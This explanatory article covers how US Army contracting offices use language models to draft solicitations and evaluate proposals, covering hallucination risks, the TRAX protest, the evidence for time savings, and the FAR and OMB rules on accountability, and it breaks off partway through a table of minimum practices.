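# Using AI in Military Contracting: Drafting Solicitations, Evaluating Proposals and Keeping the Process Accountable

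## How a military contract is awarded, and where language models enter

Military contracting is how armed forces buy goods and services from private companies, including fuel, software, building repairs and staffing for missile ranges. In the United States, contracting offices in the military services and defence agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing, and its defence supplement. Some of these offices now do part of the paperwork with language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what is likely to follow the text they are given.

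Defence contracting officers have worked since March 16, 2026 from a rewritten Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers purchases by negotiation. The rewrite applies under *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Trump administration rebranded the Defense Department in 2025. The rewrite is still provisional. The council that maintains the FAR proposed a formal version in September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

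### The order of a competitive purchase

A purchase begins when a unit needs something it cannot supply itself. Its staff, whom contracting officials call the requiring activity, write down what they need, when they need it, and where the money will come from. They then work with the contracting office to research which companies could do the work and on what terms. They may publish a request for information, a notice that asks companies about prices and capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, which sets the old and new rules side by side, the government must state that it does not intend to award a contract based on the notice, and companies' answers do not count as offers. A market research report goes into the file.

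Most of the writing comes next, when the unit's staff assemble a requirements package, the set of documents that justifies and describes the purchase. For a services contract, the main document is the performance work statement, which sets out the results the contractor must deliver. The package also includes a cost estimate made independently of any bidder, a plan for checking the contractor's work, and any justifications the law requires for that kind of purchase. The contracting office reviews the package and often sends it back.

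When the package is sound, the contracting officer turns it into a solicitation, usually a request for proposals (RFP), and posts it on the federal website SAM.gov. This official has legal authority to sign, change and end contracts for the government. A competitive RFP has to describe the requirement, the expected contract terms, the information bidders must submit, and the factors officials will use to judge the bids. In the traditional format, Section L lists what bidders must send and Section M explains how the agency will evaluate it. Companies ask questions, the contracting officer amends the RFP if the requirement changes, and bidders submit proposals by the deadline.

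An evaluation board, formally the Source Selection Evaluation Board (SSEB), then measures each proposal against the RFP and reports its findings. It does not normally compare the bids with one another or recommend a winner. The selection authority, formally the Source Selection Authority (SSA), makes that comparison, and in Army purchases worth $100 million or more an advisory council sits between the board and the authority. Before the decision, the contracting officer may set a competitive range and negotiate with the bidders in it, who can then revise their proposals. The range used to mean the most highly rated proposals. It now means those "best suited for further negotiation", according to the summary of the new wording in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency.

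The selection authority records the choice and the reasons for it in a source selection decision document, and the contracting officer signs the contract. Losing bidders receive a notice and can ask for a debriefing. A bidder that believes the agency broke the rules may file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is a congressional body, or with the US Court of Federal Claims. The agency must then produce the documents behind its decision. After award, the contractor performs the work, a government representative inspects it, and the contracting officer approves changes. This phase produces invoices, inspection reports and contract modifications, often over many years.

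### How officials choose between a better bid and a cheaper one

The revised Part 15 names four approaches to picking a winner. The simplest gives the contract to the lowest-priced bid that meets the minimum requirements. The Department of War permits this only where officials can state those requirements clearly and would gain little or nothing from a bid that exceeds them, and tells them to avoid it as far as practicable for information technology and other knowledge-based services. Two newer options are to take the highest-rated bid whose price is fair and reasonable, or to split the purchase into phases. For large services contracts, officials commonly use the fourth approach, the best-value tradeoff, which lets the government pay more for a better proposal if the expected benefits merit the extra cost.

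In a tradeoff, evaluators judge proposals on factors whose relative importance the RFP states. Price and some measure of quality must almost always be among them. The RFP also has to state whether all the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important. Evaluators then give each proposal an adjectival rating on each non-price factor, often paired with a colour, from blue for outstanding and purple for good down to red for unacceptable.

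Written findings support the ratings. A strength is a feature that raises a proposal's merit or its chance of success. The FAR defines a weakness as a flaw that "increases the risk of unsuccessful contract performance", and a significant weakness as one that increases it appreciably. A deficiency is more serious because part of the offer fails to meet a material requirement.

Suppose an Army base issues an RFP for five years of generator maintenance, and two companies bid. The RFP makes technical approach significantly more important than past performance, and those two factors together significantly more important than price.

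| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Technical approach | Good | Outstanding |
| Findings | Strength: parts store on the base. Weakness: six of fourteen mechanics still to be hired | Significant strength: all fourteen mechanics already employed. Strength: sensors that report faults early |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Price | $20.0 million | $21.4 million |

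Birch costs 7 per cent more, and no formula settles whether it is worth the extra money. The selection authority might reason that the generators power a radar, that Alder could be short of mechanics in its first months, and that avoiding an outage justifies $1.4 million under an RFP that put quality first. An equally careful official could choose Alder if the generators powered only a gymnasium. Either official has to give reasons based on true findings. If page 31 of Alder's proposal in fact names fourteen mechanics under contract, the finding of weakness is false and the authority has relied on an error in comparing the bids. Birch might still deserve to win because of its sensors, but no one has assessed the bids on that basis.

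The findings behind the ratings can decide an award, as GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) shows. The Army had bought mission support for White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX and its competitor, Southwest Range Services, both received the top rating for mission capability, the most important factor, and the selection authority saw no meaningful distinction between them on past performance or small business participation. TRAX's bid was $29.4 million cheaper, or about 6.5 per cent. But across the two mission capability subfactors, Southwest Range had five significant strengths and four strengths, while TRAX had one significant strength, four strengths and a weakness. The authority chose Southwest Range, citing that difference and the details of its strengths.

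The Army later conceded that the weakness was a mistake. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) reports that GAO still denied the protest and that TRAX went to court, alleging that the weakness was an AI hallucination nobody on the board had checked. The Army disputes how much it used AI in the evaluation. Whatever its origin, the error entered the comparison the way any false finding could: the board wrote it into its report, and the selection authority received that report.

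### What a language model does with a long document

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a document and an instruction, it calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Training on vast quantities of text makes these predictions good enough to produce fluent summaries, drafts and comparisons. Current models can take in hundreds of pages at once, so a whole proposal may fit.

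The basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the source. The model's predictions draw on both the document and patterns from training, and the two can conflict. Most proposals for base services contain a transition plan with a schedule in days. If a model is asked to summarise a proposal that lacks one, it may produce a plausible 60-day plan anyway, perhaps with a page number. A statement like this, which reads as fact but has no support in the sources, is called a hallucination. The model generates it in the same way as the correct sentences around it, and it usually looks no different from them.

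Omission is the other common failure. A model's summary may leave out the one line in an annex that limits a promise in the main text. This is more likely with long inputs, because models do not use every part of a long text equally well. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than inventions, because a reviewer can look for an invented commitment on the page the summary cites, but the summary has no page reference for an exception it left out.

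Developers reduce both problems with retrieval. The software splits the documents into passages and indexes them by meaning. When a user asks a question, it finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model then has the relevant wording in its input, and the reviewer has a citation to follow.

Errors remain, and several of them matter in contracting. The search can miss a passage because the bidder wrote "phase-in" where the question had "transition". It can also return superseded text, which is a hazard when an RFP has changed several times, as the White Sands one did. The model can misstate a passage that the search found correctly, or cite a real passage for a claim that the passage does not support. Absence is especially hard to establish. Many weaknesses are findings that the proposal does not explain something,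 and a search that returns nothing is poor evidence of that, because only someone who looks through the relevant volume can tell whether the proposal has a gap or the search failed.

Rule-based checkers are different from language models, though vendors and agencies often sell or describe both as AI. A checker applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as that the technical volume has no more than fifty pages, the signed form is present, and the line items add up to the total price. It gives the same result each time for the same file, and every failure can be traced to a particular rule, whereas a language model may word its answer differently on a second run, or even reach a different finding. But a checker cannot judge whether a staffing plan is credible, and it will pass an empty section that has the right heading. Its rules also have to be kept current. When Part 15 changed,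 Koses told General Services Administration offices to review their templates and standard procedures against the new text, and anyone who maintains a checker needs to review its rules in the same way.

Official descriptions often blur the difference between language models and simpler software. *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (Urbaniak, 2026), an Army release, credits the AI in one new platform with flagging missing documents and helping to build the solicitation. A coded checklist could flag missing documents, but drafting new text takes a language model or a person. If an office knows which kind of software performed a task, it knows what kind of mistake to look for.

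### Why contracting offices want the help

The Army's case for automation starts with the requirements package. In *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, an article from the military's news service, DVIDS, Patrick Colleran calls preparing the package the "single biggest muscle movement" before award. Colleran is an acquisition director in the office responsible for the Army's business systems. Teams have to keep hundreds of pages consistent while the requirement changes, and the pages repeat one another. If someone changes a delivery date in the work statement but not in the quality plan, bidders see a contradiction, ask about it, and sometimes protest. Colleran's office proposed the AI tools that the article describes, so he has a stake in them, but the problem is familiar.

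Contracting staff have made a related complaint. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline and Automate Procurement Requirements Documents*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Desjarlais, Tigner and King (2024) reported that contracting offices across the department receive substandard requirements documents from the units they serve, and that reworking them adds significant time. They drew on their own experience in Air Force and Army purchasing and did not measure how often this happens.

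Official figures support complaints about slow large contracts better than complaints about slow contracting in general. GAO reported in March 2024 that median award lead time, the period from solicitation to award, generally fell between fiscal years 2019 and 2022 for defence contracts and orders above $250,000. For those above $50 million it rose, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the report. These figures are now several years old, and GAO also found that the Department of Defense did not track department-wide trends and had gaps in its data.

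The published lead times also leave out much of the work that the Army most wants to automate. GAO measures from when the agency solicits offers, after the unit has written its requirements package. According to an Army notice from August 2025, described in ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI*, the largely manual drafting and review took more than a year in some cases. A tool could cut months from drafting without changing the published lead time.

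GAO found that cuts to the department's civilian workforce, some of them already planned for earlier years, became much broader in 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026). The article, written for defence contractors, warns that delays and limited capacity in functions such as procurement and auditing may persist. Staff shortages add to the pressure to use software for drafting and sorting, but they also leave fewer people to check the results.

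### AI uses at each step

People have now proposed using AI at nearly every stage of a purchase. Federal News Network's *Army tests AI to speed up solicitation writing* (2026) reports that Army Contracting Command is testing Army MAX, a platform that covers the steps from a unit's stated need to a posted solicitation, and that a future version could take in vendors' quotes and awards. How much an error matters depends heavily on the step. A contracting officer can correct a bad draft before anyone bids on it, but a false finding about a submitted proposal can help decide who wins. The lawyer Alan Chvotkin similarly told Federal News Network that using AI to check whether a bid complies with instructions differs from using it to evaluate the bid.

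| Step | Who does it | Document it leaves | AI use proposed or on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Requiring unit | Statement of need | Turn the unit's entries into a structured requirement, as Federal News Network describes |
| Market research | Requiring unit and contracting office | Market research report | Find possible vendors; summarise their answers to requests for information |
| Requirements package | Requiring unit, with contracting office review | Work statement, cost estimate, quality plan, justifications | Draft documents and carry each change through the package, as in the prototypes DVIDS describes; flag missing items |
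| Solicitation | Contracting officer | RFP and amendments | Draft the RFP and post it |
| Proposals | Bidders | Technical, past performance and price volumes | Check page limits, forms and required content |
| Evaluation | Evaluation board | Evaluation report | Locate relevant passages; draft strengths and weaknesses |
| Award | Selection authority and contracting officer | Decision document and signed contract | Draft the decision document; generate the contract |
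| Protest | Losing bidder, agency lawyers, GAO or the court | Protest filings and the agency's record | Search the file for documents that bear on each allegation |
| Performance | Contractor, government representative and contracting officer | Invoices, inspection reports, modifications | Compare invoices and deliverables with the contract's terms |

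## The tools defence contracting offices use, and what is known of their results

Defence offices began with the drafting tasks in that table. By 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the department, had a working prototype called Acqbot that generated text from a user's description of a need. It was meant to write a problem statement and then help with the notice that asks companies for solutions. According to DefenseScoop's *AI bot developed to help Defense Department write contracts faster*, the office hoped that vendors could eventually reply inside the same system and that the AI would then generate the contract. Bonnie Evangelista, who led the work, told a conference that a person reviewed the text at every point. The office was still training the model to write problem statements, and she did not expect quick success.

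The Army began a narrower pilot, called CalibrateAI, in October 2024. Albon (2024) had reported in June, in *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce*, that the Army wanted to learn about the pitfalls of AI tools as well as the opportunities. Participants could ask questions about curated sets of documents and have the tool write new text that cited them, using the retrieval method described earlier. According to ExecutiveGov, the tool was LIGER, a product of the government contractor LMI. It ran in a cloud environment at Impact Level 5, the department's security grade for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is restricted by law or policy.

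In the U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024), Jennifer Swanson, a senior Army official for data and software, predicted that the tool's citations would make its output accurate and "easily fact-checked". The pilot would also look for ways to flag possible hallucinations. The vendor supplied the software free. The Army hoped to raise productivity and find a cost-effective way to adopt such tools more widely, but it announced no numerical target for either. It would have been especially useful to know how often the cited passage supported the sentence attached to it. Citations save a reviewer time only if the reviewer opens them, and people tend to stop doing so once the first few have been right.

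### The services' own chatbots

Other staff used general-purpose chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory released one called NIPRGPT in June 2024, and the Army had CamoGPT. Army Contracting Command, the Army's main buying organisation, adapted CamoGPT by loading key regulations into a shared workspace. Staff could then ask questions about policy instead of searching for the answers (Rawlinson, 2025, *Game On*). Someone has to keep the regulations in such a workspace current, because any copy of FAR Part 15 loaded in 2025 was the wrong text for new defence purchases by March 2026.

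The command held a competition in the last three months of 2024 to encourage people to experiment. More than 1,800 people joined its training sessions and entrants submitted 84 ideas, according to *Catalyzing Change* (Groom, 2025). Two employees at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland won after each proposed using CamoGPT to turn meeting transcripts into minutes and task lists. The whole command adopted the idea.

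A second round, against the Air Force, drew 225 entries, 198 of them from Army Contracting Command. The command's best entries were closer to contracting work. One used templates to assemble determinations, the formal written decisions that a contract file needs. Another sent emails to keep the closing of finished contracts on schedule. A third built the accompanying summary of performance requirements from a performance work statement. The Air Force's standout entry turned training slides into podcasts with two AI hosts.

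The organisers counted ideas, so the totals measure enthusiasm. The evidence of time saved is weaker. Groom mentions a team that built a training programme in hours instead of weeks, and quotes comments such as "This saved me hours!" from slides that entrants used to promote their own submissions. Heather Duffy, a procurement analyst who helped run the challenge, was more guarded about CamoGPT and similar tools. "It's not always accurate," she told Rawlinson, and she did not want it to replace critical thinking.

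### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contractor personnel access to commercial models. Collins (2026), in *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil*, reports that the Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on December 31 and then made GenAI.mil its standard platform, as the Marine Corps had recently done.

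Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil and xAI's Grok was the second, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The department announced in February 2026 that OpenAI's ChatGPT would follow. A version called ChatGPT Mil arrived in September, along with a government edition of Grok. Both are cleared for controlled unclassified information. That clearance concerns where the department may process data, and a cleared model can still misread a work statement.

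Officials have published several user counts that are hard to reconcile. The department reported more than one million unique users after two months. By early July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, which are chatbots with saved instructions for a particular job, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. In September the department still put the total since launch at over 1.7 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Late that month Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that weekly figure to a senior official. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on, so either use jumped within a few weeks or officials were counting different things.

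None of these totals separates contracting staff from other users, but the companies and the department expect them to use the platform. OpenAI's intended uses include drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The department has suggested Grok for market research.

A contracting brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put three AI agents into use on April 8, 2026, according to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026). One takes the user through a market research report, another helps write the performance work statement, and the third reviews that statement. Both contract specialists and the units they serve can use the agents, and other Army contracting offices can copy the instructions and adapt them to their own templates.

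The brigade credits the agents with faster work, better quality and closer compliance with regulations, but it has published no figures for any of these. If the agent that reviews a work statement runs on the same model as the agent that drafted it, the review may not be independent, because both agents may make the same mistakes, such as treating a requirement as standard when it isn't. The brigade could test for this by planting such errors in old work statements and counting how many the review agent catches.

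### The Smart Contracting Initiative

With a general chatbot, each office has to write its own instructions. The Army has also paid companies to build software specifically for the contracting process, beginning with the requirements package. Program Executive Office Enterprise, the business-systems office where Patrick Colleran works, came up with the idea. In 2023 it pitched the project to the Army's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies to develop products the Army might use.

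The Army wanted a tool to guide teams in choosing contract types and clauses, draw on documents from past successes, and produce a request for proposals ready to post on SAM.gov. Sixty companies responded when it published the topic, and it awarded three contracts on September 4, 2024, according to DVIDS's *PEO Enterprise invigorates Army SBIR program*. The programme's ceiling was $2 million and two years. Colleran expected basic working versions by the end of 2025.

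His office used a prototype on real purchases sooner than that, producing two contract awards for supplies during fiscal year 2025, which ended in September. The supplies were probably information technology, because DVIDS describes the Army's next step as extending the tools to services and to supplies "beyond IT". The two awards show that a team could take the software's output through to a signed contract, but they are limited evidence of how well the tools would work for services. A services package has to define results and standards for work that people will perform over several years, and a vague sentence in it can cause trouble long after award.

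Army Contracting Command's *Call for Solutions* (2025) then opened a broader search, inviting companies to propose AI that would speed up contracting and reduce human error. The command's Aberdeen Proving Ground office published the call on August 27 on behalf of the Army's chief of staff and the command's headquarters. The office gave companies until September 12 to respond and later extended the deadline to September 26.

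Officials evaluated the short proposals as they came in. They finished the first batch before that autumn's government shutdown and made three awards with fiscal 2025 money, according to a December update from Army Contracting Command (2025) that did not name the winners. The shutdown interrupted the remaining evaluations. Officials had completed them by December 10, but any further awards depended on fiscal 2026 funding. The three awards already made are separate from the three small-business contracts of 2024, although the Army now discusses both efforts under the heading of smart contracting.

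In January 2026 staff at three contracting centres, Aberdeen Proving Ground, Detroit Arsenal and Rock Island, began testing AI prototypes under the initiative. One of the prototypes prepares requirements packages. The software did not yet connect to the Army Contract Writing System, the service's main contracting platform, so users had to download each document and transfer it manually. Colleran wants the tool to fill in the solicitation in that system and send the package directly to the official contract file. In the autumn of 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Army Migrates PADDS Users to Army Contract Writing System* still described his office as testing the prototypes.

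The command has meanwhile been building Army MAX itself. A contracting officer and a contract specialist at Rock Island developed it with the command's technology staff in Huntsville, Alabama, and it works much as Acqbot did three years earlier. A unit describes what it needs in a guided form, and the contracting office uses AI to draft the solicitation, then checks the draft. In a pilot in May and June 2026, the command used Army MAX to write a solicitation for latrine services at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia.

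Urbaniak says the pilot is meant to test whether the platform shortens lead times, produces compliant solicitations and is better to use. But when Federal News Network asked how much faster MAX had made the work and whether there had been bugs, the command declined to answer. In the suggestions made public, users asked for more automatic data entry and an easier way to compile requirements, which suggests that they were still doing a fair amount of typing. Latrine services are also among the most routine services contracts, so they are an easy test. The command nevertheless hoped to declare MAX fully operational before the end of 2026.

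### Software for evaluation boards

The Army wants similar help with judging bids. Army Contracting Command already has an in-house tool, FAST TRACK, that drafts findings for evaluators, according to *Accelerating the Edge* (Groom, 2025). Colleran's office has pursued two more such tools through the small-business programme.

In its 2025 request to industry, *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation*, the U.S. Army complained of slow proposal reviews, inexperienced and tired evaluators, inconsistent treatment of bidders, and departures from the criteria in the solicitation. It wanted software to cover the whole process from issuing a solicitation to awarding the contract. It expected AI to find inconsistencies in seconds that take people weeks to find, and hoped fewer protests would succeed. The Army gave no test results to support these predictions, which it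 made before choosing a company to build the software.

Two contracts under this topic started in April 2026. According to HigherGov's *W5170126CA108* (2026), a record on a site that republishes federal contract data, Valid Evaluation of Denver received one worth $2 million that runs to October 2027. HigherGov's *W5170126CA107* (2026) lists the other, which went to Innovo of Arlington, Virginia, is worth $1,998,547 and runs to July 2027. The topic and timing match the two awards Colleran had said he expected that fiscal year, so these contracts are very likely for his tools. The Army's terms called for a first working version within thirty days, which would have been in May.

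It is less clear how much the tools will do. In 2024 Colleran told DVIDS that an evaluation tool would help people hold every proposal to the same standard and would not replace them. The later request was for software that could perform "many functions traditionally performed manually by human staff". Evaluators still make the first judgement if a program only compares their finished findings and flags where two bidders were treated differently for the same flaw. If the program writes the findings, evaluators start from the program's draft.

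### DORA, a bot that does not write

Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer must determine that the company is responsible, meaning that it has the finances, record and capacity to do the work. The Army has a bot called DORA, the Determination of Responsibility Assistant, which helps with this check and does not use a language model.

In *AI in Contracting*, Jewell (2026) classes DORA as robotic process automation, which is software that carries out the steps of an existing process. One step might be to look a company up in the federal list of excluded contractors and save the result. Such software can go wrong, for example if someone types the wrong company's identifier or a database changes its layout, but a reviewer can trace the fault, as with a rule-based checker. Jewell, who heads an innovation branch at the Detroit Arsenal contracting centre, points out that the contracting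 officer still makes the determination.

He expects modest gains from any one tool. He writes that even a mundane bot can cut a task from thirty minutes to five, and that the minutes add up across hundreds of specialists. These figures are illustrative, and he doesn't link them to DORA or to any trial. He recommends aiming for drafts from language models that are 70 to 90 per cent finished, which a professional then has to question and complete. He also warns against expecting AI to save thousands of hours across a whole process.

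### The claim that packages take hours

The Army's best-known claim is much bolder. Erika Christ wrote for DVIDS in February 2026 that the package tool can cut the time it takes to complete a requirements package from weeks to hours or, in some cases, minutes. She did not say who, if anyone, had timed the work, or how many packages were involved, how long they were or what they were for. The tests at the three contracting centres had begun only the month before.

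The baseline is also unclear, because "weeks" could mean weeks of someone's labour or calendar weeks during which a draft mostly waited for colleagues who were busy with other purchases. Software can speed up the writing, but a lawyer who needs ten days to get to a package will still need ten days if AI wrote it. Christ says that contracting staff can check the package for accuracy once it is final, so at least some of the review happens after the package counts as complete. She does not mention corrections that people make later, when bidders ask questions or the contractor starts work.

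The claim is believable for drafting alone. Current models write far faster than people, and software should be able to update a delivery date across eight documents quickly. It is harder to believe that a package is complete after a few minutes, because nobody can read hundreds of pages in that time.

Even a very large cut in the time spent on the package could make only a small difference to the whole purchase. Colleran has said that a simple contract action can take seven to nine months. If the package took six weeks of a nine-month purchase, a tool that eliminated those six weeks would shorten the purchase by about 15 per cent. That saving would be well worth having, but the purchase would still take more than seven months.

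Army leaders have set a higher target for ATLAS, a planned system that would add AI throughout the Army Contract Writing System. They want it to save at least 40 per cent of the time on each contract, according to *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* (McCreary and Stock, 2026). That would be nearly sixteen weeks on the same nine-month purchase, so ATLAS would have to speed up reviews, evaluation or negotiation as well as drafting. It was still a concept when leaders presented it in April 2026.

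The same article credits the Army's procurement automation team with more than $30 million a year in cost avoidance, the only large figure for results already achieved. Cost avoidance is an estimate of what the Army would have spent without the tools. It depends on how many hours officials think each tool saves, what they assume an hour is worth, and whether staff use the saved time productively. McCreary and Stock do not explain how the figure was calculated or how much of it comes from language models rather than simpler automation such as DORA.

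### What a sound measurement would compare

A fair test would follow similar purchases with and without the tool, from the unit's first statement of need until the contractor has been at work for some months. It would record staff hours and calendar time separately. The invented figures below, for one services package, show why it matters what is counted.

| Staff hours | By hand | With a drafting tool |
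|---|---|---|
| Gathering and entering information | 10 | 10 |
| Drafting | 60 | 2 |
| Review | 12 | 24 |
| Corrections before release | 8 | 14 |
| Bidders' questions and amendments | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** |

An office that timed only the drafting would report a saving of 97 per cent, but the saving on the whole job is 35 per cent, which is still a good result. Review takes longer in this example because the reviewers did not write the text and must trace each requirement to its source. An office could increase its reported saving by reviewing less carefully, and nobody would notice for a while, so the comparison also needs a measure of quality. Experienced contracting officers could grade packages from both groups without knowing which ones the tool had drafted. The office could also count how often packages in each group needed amendments, drew protests over the solicitation,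 or led to contract changes because the original requirement was wrong.

A comparison will also favour the tool if staff use it for laptops and write the documents for missile-range services by hand, because laptops are simpler to buy. The fairest method is to assign the tool at random among purchases of similar type and value, and to keep a purchase in the tool's group even if the team gives up on the tool and finishes by hand. Otherwise, the tool's failures would be counted as results of working by hand.

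Comparing lead times in 2026 with those in 2025 would also be misleading. The Army started testing prototypes soon after a government shutdown, in a year when the rules for negotiated purchases changed and Army contracting was dealing with the effects of a federal programme that encouraged employees to resign. Any of these could affect lead times more than a drafting tool would. Comparing offices that got the tool early with similar offices still waiting for it would remove much of the distortion, since both groups went through the same events.

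The Army has some of the records it would need to tell whether its tools save time. Its contract writing system logged more than 45,000 contract actions in fiscal 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, and by October 2026 more than 9,600 people had access to it. But a unit does much of its drafting before a file reaches that system. Unless the tools record when a team began and how often the contracting office sent the package back, the Army will lack good data on this early drafting, the part of the process it set out to speed up, even though it has good data on the rest.

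## Deciding whether a tool may be used: the rules and their gaps

No acquisition regulation specifically covers using a language model to judge bids. Federal News Network noted in August 2026 that procurement rules establish who has authority to make decisions but not how far those people may use AI. A contracting office that wants to use a model on a live purchase must therefore infer whether this is allowed from rules about contractors, rules about selection officials, and general White House policy on government AI.

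### Work that only officials may do

Some tasks are inherently governmental, meaning they are so closely tied to public authority that only government personnel may perform them. Section 7.503 of the FAR, which kept its number when the government rewrote Part 7, lists examples. Defence contracting officers have had to use the new version since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*. The revised text, *FAR Overhaul*, reserves procurement tasks for government personnel that include deciding what to buy, approving requirements documents and evaluation criteria, voting on a source selection board, and awarding or terminating a contract. It also reserves the decisions that follow an award, such as ordering changes and accepting or rejecting the contractor's work.

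The same section has a second list of tasks that contractors can usually do but that may become work reserved for officials, depending on how the contractors do them. It includes help with acquisition planning, statements of work and the technical evaluation of proposals. Offices now give models much the same jobs. The two lists are hard to reconcile on voting, because the first reserves votes on source selection boards for officials, while the second includes contractors serving as "voting or nonvoting members of a source evaluation board". An office would be unwise to rely on the second list to give a contractor's software anything like a vote.

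Section 7.503 applies only to service contracts, and an Army evaluator who puts a proposal into CamoGPT has not handed the work to a contractor. The section is still the best guide to which work officials need to keep for themselves. Before the government solicits a services contract, the requiring office must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment should emphasise how far the contractor's work would restrict officials' "discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability".

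The same test applies to a model. An evaluator who gets a list of page references from it still has to make every finding herself. If she instead gets twenty weaknesses already written up and an hour to approve them, she has much less discretion in practice, even though she still casts the vote.

Another provision in Part 7 could affect the Army's plans for evaluation software. Before an agency solicits advisory and assistance services for analysing and evaluating proposals, it must determine that neither it nor another federal agency has enough people with the training and capability to do the work. Part 7 does not settle whether a software subscription counts as such a service. An office that pays a company to run proposals through a model and return an analysis has more reason to make the determination than one that buys a licence and runs the model itself.

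### The selection authority's own judgement

In the codified FAR, *15.308 Source selection decision* also requires the decision to represent the selection authority's "independent judgment", though the authority may use reports and analyses by other people. The documentation must include the reasons for any tradeoff but need not quantify the tradeoff.

The overhaul moved the source selection decision to 15.205 and the section on officials' responsibilities from 15.303 to 15.201. Vernon Edwards sets the old and new tables of contents side by side in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, a review for contracting specialists. An office buying under the new Part 15 should cite and quote 15.205. Section 15.303 now covers mistakes discovered after award, so an old template could send a reader to the wrong rule. The department keeps its current deviations for each part on one page, the Defense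 Acquisition Regulations System's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*.

A selection authority's independent judgement is a limited safeguard against a model's errors, because the authority is entitled to work from the board's report. The Public Contracting Institute's *independent judgment of source selection authority* describes *Peraton*, a 2022 case in which GAO rejected a claim that a selection authority had failed to exercise her own judgement.

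In the TRAX dispute, the Army said its selection authority did not use AI to evaluate proposals but, according to TRAX, the Army would not say whether the evaluation board had. The Army's answer addresses the independent-judgement rule but leaves open whether AI wrote any of the findings.

### When a use counts as high-impact

Agencies have extra duties when their use of AI is high-impact. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the test in memorandum M-25-21, which its director signed in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

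- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

A contracting office has to apply both parts of the definition. The first concerns how much the decision depends on the model. A use stays in the category even with human oversight, so an office cannot avoid the label just by having an evaluator sign the report. But a model can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it.

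In the generator purchase described earlier, suppose a model finds the pages on staffing, and an evaluator reads them and writes the finding. The model's output is then hardly a principal basis for the award. The output could be a principal basis if the model drafts most of the strengths and weaknesses, the board adopts them, and the selection authority chooses Birch because of them. The test requires only *a* principal basis, so an output can meet it even when the price or a human finding mattered just as much.

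The second part concerns what the decision affects, and bid evaluation fits it poorly. Losing a contract can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but a contract is not obviously a programme or a critical government service to which the company needs access. An office could argue that a missile range is a strategic asset, or that the generators protect people's safety, but those arguments are weak for a latrine or office-supply contract. On the most natural reading, many bid evaluations fall outside the category however heavily the board relies on a model, though an agency can still apply the safeguards.

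Vought also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. Procurement is not among them, but two of the categories could cover contracting work. One is the design, construction or testing of equipment or infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. A model that sets the technical requirements for a fuel tank might qualify, so drafting can be high-impact even when evaluation is not. The other is translation, when the responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision. A contracting office overseas that uses a model to translate local companies' bids should check whether that category applies before it starts.

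Because listed uses are presumed to be high-impact, an office that decides one is not must have an official explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The memorandum does not require a similar explanation for unlisted uses, such as bid evaluation. Chief AI officers must have a process for identifying and documenting high-impact uses, and they can revisit any determination, but they can't review an evaluation board's use of a chatbot if nobody tells them about it.

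Vought's definition of AI excludes robotic process automation and other systems that follow only rules written by people, so the policy does not cover the Army's DORA bot or rule-based checkers. If a vendor adds a language model to such a checker, the policy does cover the new function.

### What the minimum practices would require

An agency with a high-impact use of AI must follow seven minimum practices. The right-hand column below applies them to a tool that drafts findings for an evaluation board.

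| Practice | What it could mean for an evaluation tool |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Run old proposals through the tool and compare its findings with the proposals' text |
| Complete an impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and risks; have someone outside the development team review it; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitor performance | Repeat the tests after a model update or when the office uses the tool on a new kind of purchase |
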